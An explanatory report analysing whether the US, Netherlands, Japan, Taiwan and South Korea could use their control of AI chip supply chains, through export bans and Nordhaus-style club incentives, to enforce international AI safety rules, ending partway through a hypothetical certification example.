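# Chipmaking countries as an enforcement club for AI safety

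## What the five countries control in advanced chipmaking

An AI chip is a processor built to do the vast number of multiplications needed to train and run AI systems. Firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea ("the five") control the steps needed to make the most advanced ones. Their governments could in principle sell chips and chipmaking machines to states that accept AI safety rules and refuse them to states that do not. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar club for the climate, whose members would cut emissions and put a tariff on imports from non-members. Whether control of chips could be used to enforce AI safety rules depends first on how much of chipmaking the five control.

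The rules would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Developers train these systems by running many thousands of chips together for months, and the processing power this takes, known as compute, has grown very quickly. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. Another jump of that size by 2030 would take tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of power. If progress continues to require compute on this scale, which Belfield assumes but does not try to prove, a state that cannot get the chips cannot train frontier systems.

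O'Keefe (2024) writes in *Chips for Peace* that the US and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the supply chain's total value. But value is a poor guide to leverage, because even a cheap part can stop a production line if only one firm makes it. Leverage depends more on chokepoints, the steps with so few suppliers that their governments can block everyone downstream.

### From design to data centre

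Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the world's AI chips and owns no chip factory. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design their own, and Huawei is the nearest equivalent in China. All of these designers need electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of what a chip should do into a layout that a factory can print. Nobody could do this by hand, because a modern flagship chip has 50 to 200 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Factories also impose more than 25,000 design rules at the "3-nanometre" generation of manufacturing (smaller numbers mean newer processes).

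*EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the combined market share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA at over 85%. TrendForce News' *Chinese EDA Consolidation Falters as Empyrean Drops Xpeedic Acquisition* (2025) puts it at 74% for 2024, so the figure depends heavily on how the market is defined. Control of a single tool can matter more than the combined share. Siemens's Calibre, which checks a finished layout against the factory's rules, has over 85% of its niche, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel all expect a design to pass its checks before they manufacture it. Most customers now subscribe, so they lose the tools if they stop paying. China supplied a little over 10% of its own EDA needs in 2024. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) reports that the Chinese firm Empyrean is now buying companies to fill gaps in its range,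 including in verification and in the placing and wiring of components.

In lithography, the factory prints the layout onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, by shining patterned light on a light-sensitive coating, layer after layer. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a film of water under the lens to sharpen the image. The newer EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and print much finer lines in one pass. A factory with only DUV machines can partly make up the difference by exposing the same layer several times, though this is slower and produces more defective chips. Governments therefore control both types of machine. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. It shipped 48 of them in 2025, along with 131 immersion DUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue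 by 2030*.

Between exposures, other machines deposit thin films, etch them, clean the wafer and measure the result. The largest suppliers of these machines are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the US and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japanese companies such as Shin-Etsu and JSR also supply many of the wafers and coatings. Controlling exports of these machines is difficult because American and Japanese firms compete to sell several of the same types, so a ban by one government alone would shift sales to the other country's firms. Chinese toolmakers are also further along in etching and deposition than in lithography.

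Taiwan's TSMC dominates the foundry business, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives it 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 66% two years earlier. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC at 72.5% for the second quarter, South Korea's Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. These figures overstate how close SMIC is to the leaders in advanced chipmaking, because they cover chips of every kind, and much of SMIC's growth came from parts for PCs and notebooks and from the supporting chips in AI servers. For advanced AI chips, O'Keefe put TSMC's share at 90% in 2024.

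TSMC has rivals at the leading edge. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. Those chips were processors for laptops and phones, not data-centre AI chips. Since Intel is American and Samsung is South Korean, moving orders to them from TSMC would shift leverage among the five countries without reducing the group's overall leverage.

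An AI chip also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary memory chips (DRAM), wired together vertically and placed right beside the processor. Three companies make almost all of it. The two South Korean ones, SK hynix and Samsung, took 83% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The order among the three can change fast. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports that Samsung's share rose from 21% to 33% in a single quarter. China's CXMT is absent from the HBM figures, but it is the most likely newcomer because its share of all DRAM rose from 4% to 10% in a year.

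Packaging then joins processor and memory on one base. TSMC leads here too, with a method it calls CoWoS. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) gives the capacity target for CoWoS as 125,000 wafers a month. Demand for advanced packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026, so a country with both the processor and the memory could be unable to get them packaged. Last, companies such as Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan and Dell in the US build the packaged chips into servers. That step is hardly a chokepoint, because Chinese firms also build servers in large numbers, though they lack the chips to put in them.

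| Step | Main firms | Share and date | Nearest substitute outside the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (German-owned) | 31%, 30% and 13% in 2024 (TrendForce News) | Empyrean (China) |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon (US) | Nvidia has most of the market | Huawei (China) |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Sole maker (O'Keefe, 2024) | None on sale |
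| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML; Nikon (Japan) | ASML far ahead | Chinese machines in development |
| Other tools and materials | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron, Shin-Etsu, JSR (Japan) | Differs by machine and material | Naura, AMEC (China) |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (US) | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6% of foundry revenue, Q3 2026 (Counterpoint Research) | SMIC (China), 5% |
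| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18%, Q2 2026 (Counterpoint Research) | CXMT (China) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan); Amkor (US) | TSMC leads | JCET (China) |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta (Taiwan); Dell (US) | Many suppliers | Lenovo, Inspur (China) |

Refusing to sell chips constrains a buyer much sooner than refusing to sell the machines that make them. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a buyer cannot rely on a stockpile for long, as Belfield points out. Machines can last for decades. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, describes a line of lithography machines from the early 1990s, nearly all of which still run. A factory that bought its equipment before a ban can therefore keep producing for a long time if someone maintains the machines.

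### Who is missing from the list

Germany has a strong claim to be a sixth member. Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company, is ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors, and ASML tells investors that a long interruption at Zeiss would effectively put ASML out of business. Trumpf, also German, makes the lasers that generate EUV light. heise online's *Lithography systems* names both firms as a reason ASML can raise its output only gradually. Siemens, another German company, has owned Calibre since buying the American firm Mentor Graphics in 2017.

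The German government has so far not used any of this to exert pressure of its own. But Germany was one of five EU states that backed the Netherlands against the MATCH Act, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua relays reporting by POLITICO. The act is a US bill that would extend American controls on chipmaking equipment to allied firms. A club that relied on Dutch machines would in practice need German consent as well. O'Keefe also names the United Kingdom as a holder of key intellectual property or inputs.

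The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia carry out none of the steps in the table, but they host large data centres and can rent out the chips in them over the internet to customers anywhere. Belfield singles out both countries as large importers of advanced chips without effective rules for frontier AI. Even if the five countries refused to supply chips to a state that had not accepted the rules, that state could still train its systems in a third country.

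### How an export control works

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or services go to listed places or buyers. The control list describes the goods by technical thresholds, such as a chip's processing performance. A company whose product meets the description applies for a licence, and officials grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. ASML needs licences under Dutch, US and other laws for its EUV machines and for certain immersion DUV machines. A safety club would probably use the same licensing system, with good conduct in AI development as one of the conditions.

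Other rules depend on the buyer rather than the product. The US keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions, and a seller generally needs a licence to send them anything that falls under US export law. In autumn 2025 the US extended the list to any firm at least half owned by listed parties. It then suspended the extension until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade agreement with China, so Washington already trades these controls against other interests. US law also restricts how American citizens and residents may support advanced chip factories in China, even where the equipment is foreign, which matters a great deal for machines that need constant servicing.

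The furthest-reaching instrument is the US foreign direct product rule. It applies US export law to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Suppose TSMC makes an advanced AI chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, who designed it with Synopsys software, and TSMC etches it with machines from Lam Research. TSMC then needs a US licence to deliver the chip, even though it has never been in the United States. The US used the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC. Because practically every advanced factory contains American tools, the rule gives the US legal power over chipmaking in the other four countries that none of them has over chipmaking in the US.

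The present controls date from October 2022, when the US, acting largely alone, restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023, and the US lowered its thresholds for chips that October. The US added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. In May 2025 it reportedly ordered the three big makers of chip-design software (EDA) to stop selling to China without a licence, then eased the order in July. In November 2025 the EU extended the Dutch licence requirement for immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines to all its member states. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, until then barred, to approved customers in China.

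### Why governments control chips and not data or algorithms

Training an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy for almost nothing and send abroad without going through customs, and no count of the copies exists. Chips are physical objects that a government can count, and the data centres that hold them in bulk are large buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Belfield thinks a registry of advanced AI chips could start with reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). The registry could also exclude nearly all of the electronics trade, since Belfield and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip.

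Belfield compares chips with nuclear technology to show how few firms are involved in chipmaking. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states, keeps a list of dual-use goods, which have civilian uses but could also help to build a bomb. Each item on the list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. The difference is real but somewhat overstated, because the nuclear list includes general industrial goods such as machine tools, which many firms would make anyway, and "many steps" leaves out those with more firms, such as server assembly. These caveats don't apply to EUV machines and HBM.

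However, O'Keefe notes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A state that refuses to export them, or the machines that make them, gives up a lot of ordinary business. Customers in China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, even though the company could not sell its best machines there.

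## How a climate club works, and what changes when the penalty is a ban on chips

The penalty in Nordhaus's climate club is a tariff on imports, which raises money for the country that charges it. A ban on chip exports instead loses the exporting country sales, and this is the main difference between the two penalties. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) relies on the tariff's benefit to the country charging it to argue that a club could hold together, so the argument may not apply to a club that bans chip exports.

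### Why countries free-ride

A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, but the whole world benefits, including countries that contribute nothing. Under international law, no one can make those countries contribute, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. So each government is tempted to free-ride by relying on other countries' cuts while making few of its own.

Nordhaus puts this into an equation. The welfare of country i is its output, minus what it spends on cutting emissions, minus the climate damage it suffers:

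Wᵢ = θᵢQ − αμᵢ²θᵢQ − γθᵢE

Q is world output and θᵢ is the country's share of it. The country cuts a fraction μᵢ of its emissions, and α sets how expensive those cuts are. E is the world's total emissions, and γ is the global social cost of carbon, the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does to the world. For simplicity, countries differ only in size.

Free-riding comes from the last term. Cutting one ton saves the world γ but saves country i only θᵢγ. A government that considers only its own citizens will cut emissions until cutting one more ton would cost more than θᵢγ. Its carbon price is therefore its share of world output times the global social cost of carbon. Ten countries of equal size would each set a price one-tenth of the efficient one. With actual country sizes, the average is about 12% of the efficient price, and a more detailed model with 12 regions gives 11%.

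AI precautions create the same problem if the dangers cross borders. A country that makes its companies delay a model for safety tests bears all the losses from the delay, while every country benefits from the lower risk.

Countries could try to do better by forming a coalition in which each member counts the benefits to all members when deciding how much to cut. Nordhaus finds that such coalitions stop at two or three members when countries are identical, and simple arithmetic with his equations shows why. In suitable units, a country acting alone cuts its emissions by 1, at a cost of ½, and every country gains 1 from each unit cut anywhere. In a coalition of m countries, each member cuts m units at a cost of m²/2. Together they cut m² units, so each member's net gain is m²/2. If a country leaves, it goes back to cutting 1 unit and the remaining members reduce their cuts to m − 1 units each,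 so its net gain is (m − 1)² + ½.

| Members | Net gain from staying | Net gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

Once a coalition has four or more members, a country is better off leaving. In a larger coalition, each member has to do more, and a country that leaves benefits more from the others' efforts. Ten equal countries would end up in five pairs, with an average carbon price one-fifth of the efficient level. That is twice the price they would reach without cooperating, but still very low.

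The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, had no penalty for staying out. When Nordhaus started his simulations with Kyoto's original members, cooperation collapsed completely in every run. The real treaty did not do much better. *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, Nordhaus's article for general readers in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the treaty as first designed would have covered 63% of global emissions in 1990, but that it actually covered barely one-fifth in 2012.

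### What a tariff adds

Members of Nordhaus's club agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, including goods unrelated to carbon. He calls the tariff an external penalty because it uses trade, where countries have a lot to lose, to change their behaviour on climate. Without a link to another issue, members can punish a free-rider only by cutting their own emissions less, which hurts the members too.

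In his worked example, the United States decides whether to join when all other high-income countries are in and the carbon price is $25 a ton. With no tariff, the US would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club, because it would spend $11.9 billion on cutting emissions instead of $0.3 billion and avoid only $3.4 billion in extra climate damage. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside.

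Of that swing of about $52 billion, only $15.6 billion is the loss the US avoids by not facing the tariff. The other $36.7 billion is what the US gains by charging the tariff on countries still outside the club. This split matters for chips because a state that accepted AI safety rules in return for chips would get the chips but earn nothing from other states' exclusion, unless it sold chips itself. Without the $36.7 billion, the American gain from joining shrinks to $7.4 billion. The US would still join, but the decision would be much closer.

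Nordhaus then ran a model of 15 regions with four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from 0% to 10%. His program repeatedly picked random groups of regions and let them join or leave the club if every region in the group gained, until no group could gain this way.

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | None |
| $12.50 or $25 | 2% or more | All |
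| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with no stable membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with no stable membership |

A small tariff is enough to enforce a modest carbon price, but even a 10% tariff fails to bring every country into the club at a carbon price of $100. The cost of cutting emissions rises roughly with the square of the carbon price, so going from $25 to $100 multiplies that cost by about sixteen, while the tariff does no more harm than before. At $100, most countries prefer to pay the tariff, and staying out costs them even less because so few members charge it.

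This is probably the most useful result for AI. A requirement to publish a safety plan is like a low carbon price, and a modest penalty might enforce it. A requirement to stop training the most capable systems is more like a carbon price of $100 a ton. China also looks like one of the more reluctant members, even in the climate case. It joined in 63% of the simulations with a tariff, compared with 70% for the US and 83% for the European Union.

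Two of Nordhaus's assumptions make his club look easier than a chip club would be. He assumes that nobody retaliates, because countries would first amend trade law to forbid it, and that every ton of emissions does the same damage. If there were a catastrophic threshold, he notes, many different combinations of cuts could keep the world below it, and membership could become unstable when several countries moved at once. Some of the dangers people fear from AI have such a threshold, since a single badly controlled system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a club that included nearly every country could still fail. But a government that believed in such a threshold would have its own reasons to be careful and would need less outside pressure.

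### What later models and real clubs add

Later economists have relaxed several of these assumptions. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) allow outsiders to retaliate with their own trade taxes, then look for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join. It was $53 a ton if the EU and the US founded the club, and $89 if China was also a founder. More founders make the club's market bigger, so being shut out of it hurts more. China's economy strengthens the club only if China is a member, which is relevant to proposals to make China a founder of an AI agreement.

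Another way to get outsiders to comply is to ask less of them. In *Tiered Climate Clubs*, Iverson (2024) has a first tier of countries set a high carbon price, while everyone else must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. With the US and the EU in the first tier, that fraction is 43%, and the world makes 32% of the efficient emissions cuts, compared with 9% if the two form an ordinary club that nobody else joins. The exact numbers are uncertain because Iverson assumes that the fraction a first tier can demand without starting a trade war is proportional to its share of world output, a choice he calls ad hoc. But the basic idea also applies to AI, where the five could hold themselves to stricter rules than they ask of an outsider.

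*A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) also varies the terms, but it proposes leniency only for developing countries with low emissions, not for the largest emitters. An AI club could hardly do the same, because China is the outsider that matters most and any leniency would have to be for China.

Nordhaus (2021), in *Climate Club Futures*, extended his model over many periods and found that tariffs and rapid technical progress can achieve deep emissions cuts together, but neither can alone. Tariffs cannot enforce very expensive cuts, and without tariffs countries free-ride even when cuts are fairly cheap. For AI, the equivalent of technical progress would be research that makes the club's safety precautions cheaper for outsiders to adopt.

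Unger's *Climate club politics* (2026) reviewed 136 publications and found no climate club in operation that uses tariffs. The Climate Club that the G7 countries launched in 2022 has no such penalty and has grown to 46 members. Most existing clubs share knowledge and give technical help. Some recruit countries that have little left to do. For example, most members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance either used no coal when they joined or had already gone a long way towards giving it up. This fits Nordhaus's prediction that a club without penalties will be small or undemanding, but it does not show that a club with penalties would succeed.

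The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a better precedent because it did restrict trade with outsiders. The original text of the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. From 1993, it also barred developing countries in the treaty from exporting the chemicals to non-members. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing those products from non-members. The amended version extends the import bans to further groups of chemicals. The export ban is the closest of these measures to a chip ban, since it withholds the good itself.

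Every country eventually joined, but it is unclear how much the trade measures contributed. China and India, which could make the chemicals themselves, joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for developing countries' costs. A chip club could face the same problem, because a ban is weakest against a state that can make its own chips, and such a state may also want payment.

### Testing chips against Nordhaus's four conditions

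Nordhaus lists four conditions for a successful club. The club needs a shared benefit that resembles a public good. Every member must be better off for belonging, even after paying dues. Members must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders without much loss to themselves, and no member should want to leave.

A chip club meets the condition about a shared benefit if its rules make AI safer, because everyone would then gain. Chips differ in that one company's purchase leaves fewer for others. This helps the club a little while demand exceeds supply, because a manufacturer that loses an outsider's orders can sell much of the same output to members. Once the shortage ends, the manufacturer can no longer count on replacing those orders.

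The requirement that every member be better off is harder to meet, because the losses would be uneven. The Netherlands would give up a large part of ASML's sales, while a member that sells little to the outsider would get the same reduction in risk and lose little. Members could compensate each other, but Nordhaus leaves such payments out of his model because they can make a club unstable. Suppose three countries have a gain of 300 to share and a majority decides how. They might start with 100 each. Two can then agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of those two a better deal, and so on without end. A fixed formula agreed in advance, such as compensation in proportion to lost exports, might limit the haggling.

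The biggest weakness of a chip ban as a penalty is its cost to the countries that impose it. In Nordhaus's model, an extra 1% tariff on Chinese goods raises American national income by 0.1%, so the US has a selfish reason to impose the tariff. He contrasts this with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which would raise energy prices in Europe. A chip ban is more like the energy sanctions, because the countries imposing it lose chip revenue every year that it lasts.

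A tax on chips sold to outsiders would avoid this problem. A seller with few rivals could pass much of the tax on to the buyer, and the seller's government would collect the money. But the outsider could still buy chips at the higher price and use them to train whatever it liked. The five would have to choose between a penalty that pays for itself and one that limits what an outsider can build.

The main advantage of a chip ban over tariffs is that it limits an outsider directly. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also studied carbon border taxes, which governments charge without offering to exempt countries that join a club. These taxes achieved only 3.4% of the reduction in emissions that full cooperation could add, partly because most emissions come from goods that never cross a border. A chip ban could do much more without anyone joining, since developers cannot train frontier AI without compute.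 Even a failed club might therefore reduce risk, if the outsider's AI development is a large part of the danger and the ban slows it.

The same advantage makes the club's promise to lift the ban harder to believe. Members of a climate club want the outsider to join, because its emissions hardly fall until it does. But the five might be content to leave a chip ban in place for good, especially if they also see the outsider as a military rival. An outsider that suspects this has little reason to accept safety rules, since it expects to go without chips either way.

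A member's incentive to leave depends on whether it can profit from breaking the ban. If two companies in different countries sell the same machine, and an outsider spends $10 billion a year on it, split evenly between them, a joint ban costs each company $5 billion a year in sales. If one country then drops out, its company can take the full $10 billion, twice what it sold before the ban. A sole supplier's government would also like the sales back, but it does not have to worry about a rival taking them.

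### When would an outsider accept the rules?

A simple inequality illustrates how these considerations combine. It does not come from Nordhaus or the later models, and its numbers are invented.

Let V be the value to an outsider of access to the five's chips and chipmaking tools. If the outsider refuses the safety condition, the five keep up the ban with probability q. While the ban lasts, the outsider can replace a share s of V with its own products. It gets a share e of the remainder by evading the ban, for example by smuggling chips or renting them in another country. It loses the remaining (1 − s)(1 − e)V, so its expected loss from refusing is q(1 − s)(1 − e)V.

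If the outsider complies, it pays a net cost c. This includes slower development and whatever inspections it has to put up with, minus the value to the outsider of safer AI. Compliance may not bring the chips back, because the five might break their word or find some other reason for a ban. Let r be the probability that it does. The outsider then gains by complying if

r · q · (1 − s) · (1 − e) · V > c

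In this joining condition, the left side is the largest loss an outsider would accept to comply. The results below use V = 100.

| Case | r | q | s | e | Left side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Outsider makes more of its own chips | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 23 |
| Outsider doubts the promise | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 22 |

If complying costs 30, the outsider accepts the rules in the first case and refuses in the other two. Its doubts about the promise harm the club as much as a doubling of the share it can replace. The five have little control over an outsider's factories, but a good deal over whether they keep their own promises.

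Because the factors are multiplied together, a high value for one cannot make up for a value near zero in another. If r is zero, even a perfectly enforced ban on irreplaceable chips gives the outsider no reason to comply. The formula also describes a tariff club, where most of the factors are favourable. Members profit from the tariff, so they are likely to keep it. Outsiders cannot easily replace their richest customers, and members have no strong motive to keep punishing a country after it joins.

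The six quantities in the condition are not fully independent, and they change over time. A ban gives the outsider's own chipmakers a captive market, so s tends to rise the longer the ban lasts. Meanwhile, cheaper safety methods would lower c, as cheaper clean energy does in Nordhaus's later model. The club's prospects depend partly on which happens faster. V might grow a great deal as AI becomes more useful, which by itself would help the club, but c could grow too, because a country that slows its AI development to meet a safety condition gives up more when AI is worth more.

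The joining condition also implies that, if the five want lasting compliance, they should offer outsiders chips first and be very slow to offer lithography machines. An outsider that receives chips has to keep coming back for newer ones. One that receives the machines can use them for decades, which raises its s for good, so it could accept the rules, import the machines and then drop the rules.

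### Which governments each ban needs

The club does not need all five countries for every ban. A government can block a step in chipmaking on its own if its company is the only supplier, but when several companies compete, all of their governments have to take part or buyers will switch suppliers.

| What the club withholds | Governments that must agree | If one stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips from Nvidia and other US designers | United States | No ban |
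| Manufacture of an outsider's own advanced designs | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Orders can move between TSMC, Samsung and Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Without South Korea, over 80% of supply stays on sale |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | No ban |
| Immersion DUV machines | Netherlands, Japan | Without Japan, Nikon can still sell |
| Etching and deposition tools | United States, Japan | The other country's companies take the sales |
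| Design software | United States, and perhaps Germany | Siemens is German, though its main tools came from an American firm |

A ban on supplying finished chips and on making them to order needs the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Stopping an outsider from building its own factories also requires the Netherlands and Japan. Without those two countries, the club could still put pressure on an outsider for a few years, but it would probably lose its leverage as the outsider's factories opened.

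The table shows whose agreement the club needs if each government controls only its own companies. Under its foreign direct product rule, however, the US could legally order a Korean or Japanese company to stop selling even if that company's government objected. That may keep a ban in place for a while, but it is a poor basis for a club, because those governments would have a strong reason to help their companies stop using American parts.

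Lifting a ban also takes more agreement than imposing one. An outsider cannot use an AI chip without a designer, a factory and memory, so one government that controls a whole step can impose a ban by itself. Restoring access requires licences from every government along the chain. If an outsider complies and needs approval from all five, and each is independently 95% likely to keep its word, the chance that all of them do is about 77%. Adding governments to the club can close off alternative suppliers, which raises q, but each extra government with a veto over licences lowers r.

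## The case for offering chips in exchange for safety rules

Supporters of a conditional club point out that governments already restrict chips. Washington has sometimes loosened its controls on China, as it did for the H200, but not in return for rules on frontier AI, so China gains no chips by regulating its developers well. In the joining condition, r, the probability that compliance restores access, is therefore close to zero. Belfield argues that a safety condition would be less hostile than the present controls because an excluded state could earn access to chips by complying.

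More broadly, supporters argue that AI built carelessly in one country could harm people in others. Someone thousands of kilometres from the data centre could misuse a model over the internet or release a pathogen that AI helped to design. National laws alone cannot deal with this, and a country with strict laws may lose talent and investment to one with lax laws. The states that control the chip supply could stop this race to the bottom by supplying only countries with adequate rules. Supporters expect most countries to prefer accepting the rules to going without chips. The club could also start without China's consent.

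### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would audit whether each country had adopted the agreed rules and whether its regulators could enforce them, then grant or refuse the whole country a certificate. National regulators would normally inspect the companies, partly to protect secrets, since international staff who inspected a leading lab could learn how to build its systems. The scheme excludes AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

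The rules might require three kinds of licence. Developers would need one for each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations and another to operate as a frontier AI company. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and their operators would have to account for every chip and turn away unlicensed developers. These numbers are examples, and the threshold for models was low even in 2023, since GPT-4 had used about twenty times as many operations. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust that threshold.

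The proposal is modeled on three existing bodies, none of which can punish a country by itself. One is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results. Countries with large aviation markets then enforce its standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of them, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related rules.

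Shipping works much the same way. The International Maritime Organization audits governments, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fail to meet its standards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does the equivalent for money laundering. It has 40 recommendations and puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Its evaluators also check 11 practical outcomes, because a country can pass a good law and never enforce it.

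The record of these bodies is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. According to Trager and colleagues, the share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. That figure measures adoption of the rules, and no one knows how much money laundering they prevented. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous rise in traffic, but aircraft also improved a great deal. The great powers also all want safe flights, while their interests in AI diverge more, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. As one remedy, they suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the most advanced AI states, presumably including China, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology.

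### Closing the market as well as the supply

Members would put pressure on an uncertified country by refusing to import products whose supply chains included AI from that country. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to it.

The import ban makes up for a weakness of the chip ban, because even an outsider that makes its own chips loses sales if foreign customers can't buy its AI products. In the earlier example, an outsider that could replace 60% of its purchases refused the rules because it expected to lose 30 by complying and only 23 by refusing. Suppose an import ban would make it lose another 20, with the same chances of evasion, of the ban lasting and of the five keeping their promise. That raises its expected loss from refusing by about 12, to 35, which is more than it would lose by complying, so it would accept the rules.

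An import ban is also cheaper for members, since it shields their own AI companies from competition. But it would be hard to police, because customs officers cannot easily tell which model wrote the code inside a product, whereas they can count chips. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that the legal tools would have to develop further.

### Making enforcement the default

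International penalties often fail because some government has to impose them. Suppose a member of the club starts selling chips to an uncertified state. Under an ordinary agreement, every other member must decide whether to punish the seller. A member that does so loses trade and goodwill, so each is tempted to leave the punishment to the others.

Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. To be certified, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. If a member repealed them to sell chips, it would lose its certificate, and the restrictions already in force in all the other member states would then apply to it, so no government would need to find the political will to punish it. Governments that wanted to spare the offender would have to agree to change the international rules, so the difficulty of getting governments to act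 together would help enforcement. Any government that made an exception on its own would risk losing its own certificate.

Some evidence supports building penalties into an agreement. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review of international treaties by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties that provided for enforcement through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This may partly be because governments are more willing to accept penalties for breaking promises they already intend to keep.

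The mechanism should work well against a small member, but much less well against one that the others depend on. If the United States lost its certificate, the other members' laws would require them to stop buying American AI and could require TSMC to stop supplying Nvidia. Their governments would be more likely to change the laws than to enforce them. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that weakened or ended the agreement. This is a serious problem for a chip club, because it would struggle most to punish some of the countries whose cooperation it needs most.

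The restrictions would also have to survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Nordhaus assumed that governments would amend trade law to allow his tariff, but Trager and colleagues think their restrictions could pass under existing law. Governments may restrict trade when necessary to protect life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a cover for protectionism. WTO panels decide whether a measure is necessary by weighing the importance of its goal, how much it contributes to that goal, and how much it restricts trade. They also ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

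Preventing a catastrophe would easily count as important, but it would be harder to show that the ban reduced the danger and that no milder measure would do. An agreed international standard would help, because WTO rules on technical barriers to trade rely heavily on such standards. A government could instead invoke the security exception, which covers any action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests. That is probably an easier defence, but if the five defend the ban on grounds of national security, outsiders will have one more reason to doubt that adopting safety rules will end it.

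### How a country would get certified

A hypothetical country has cheap electricity, one company that trains large models and a data centre with 40,000 advanced chips. The steps in this example follow the scheme of Trager and colleagues.

The country fails the organisation's first audit. Its law requires safety tests for frontier models, but the regulator has six employees and has never inspected the data centre, whose operator does not ask customers what they are training. Chipmakers in member states can no longer supply the data centre, and local software firms cannot sell members any product that uses the home-grown model. The 40,000 chips still work, but the operator cannot replace them with newer ones.

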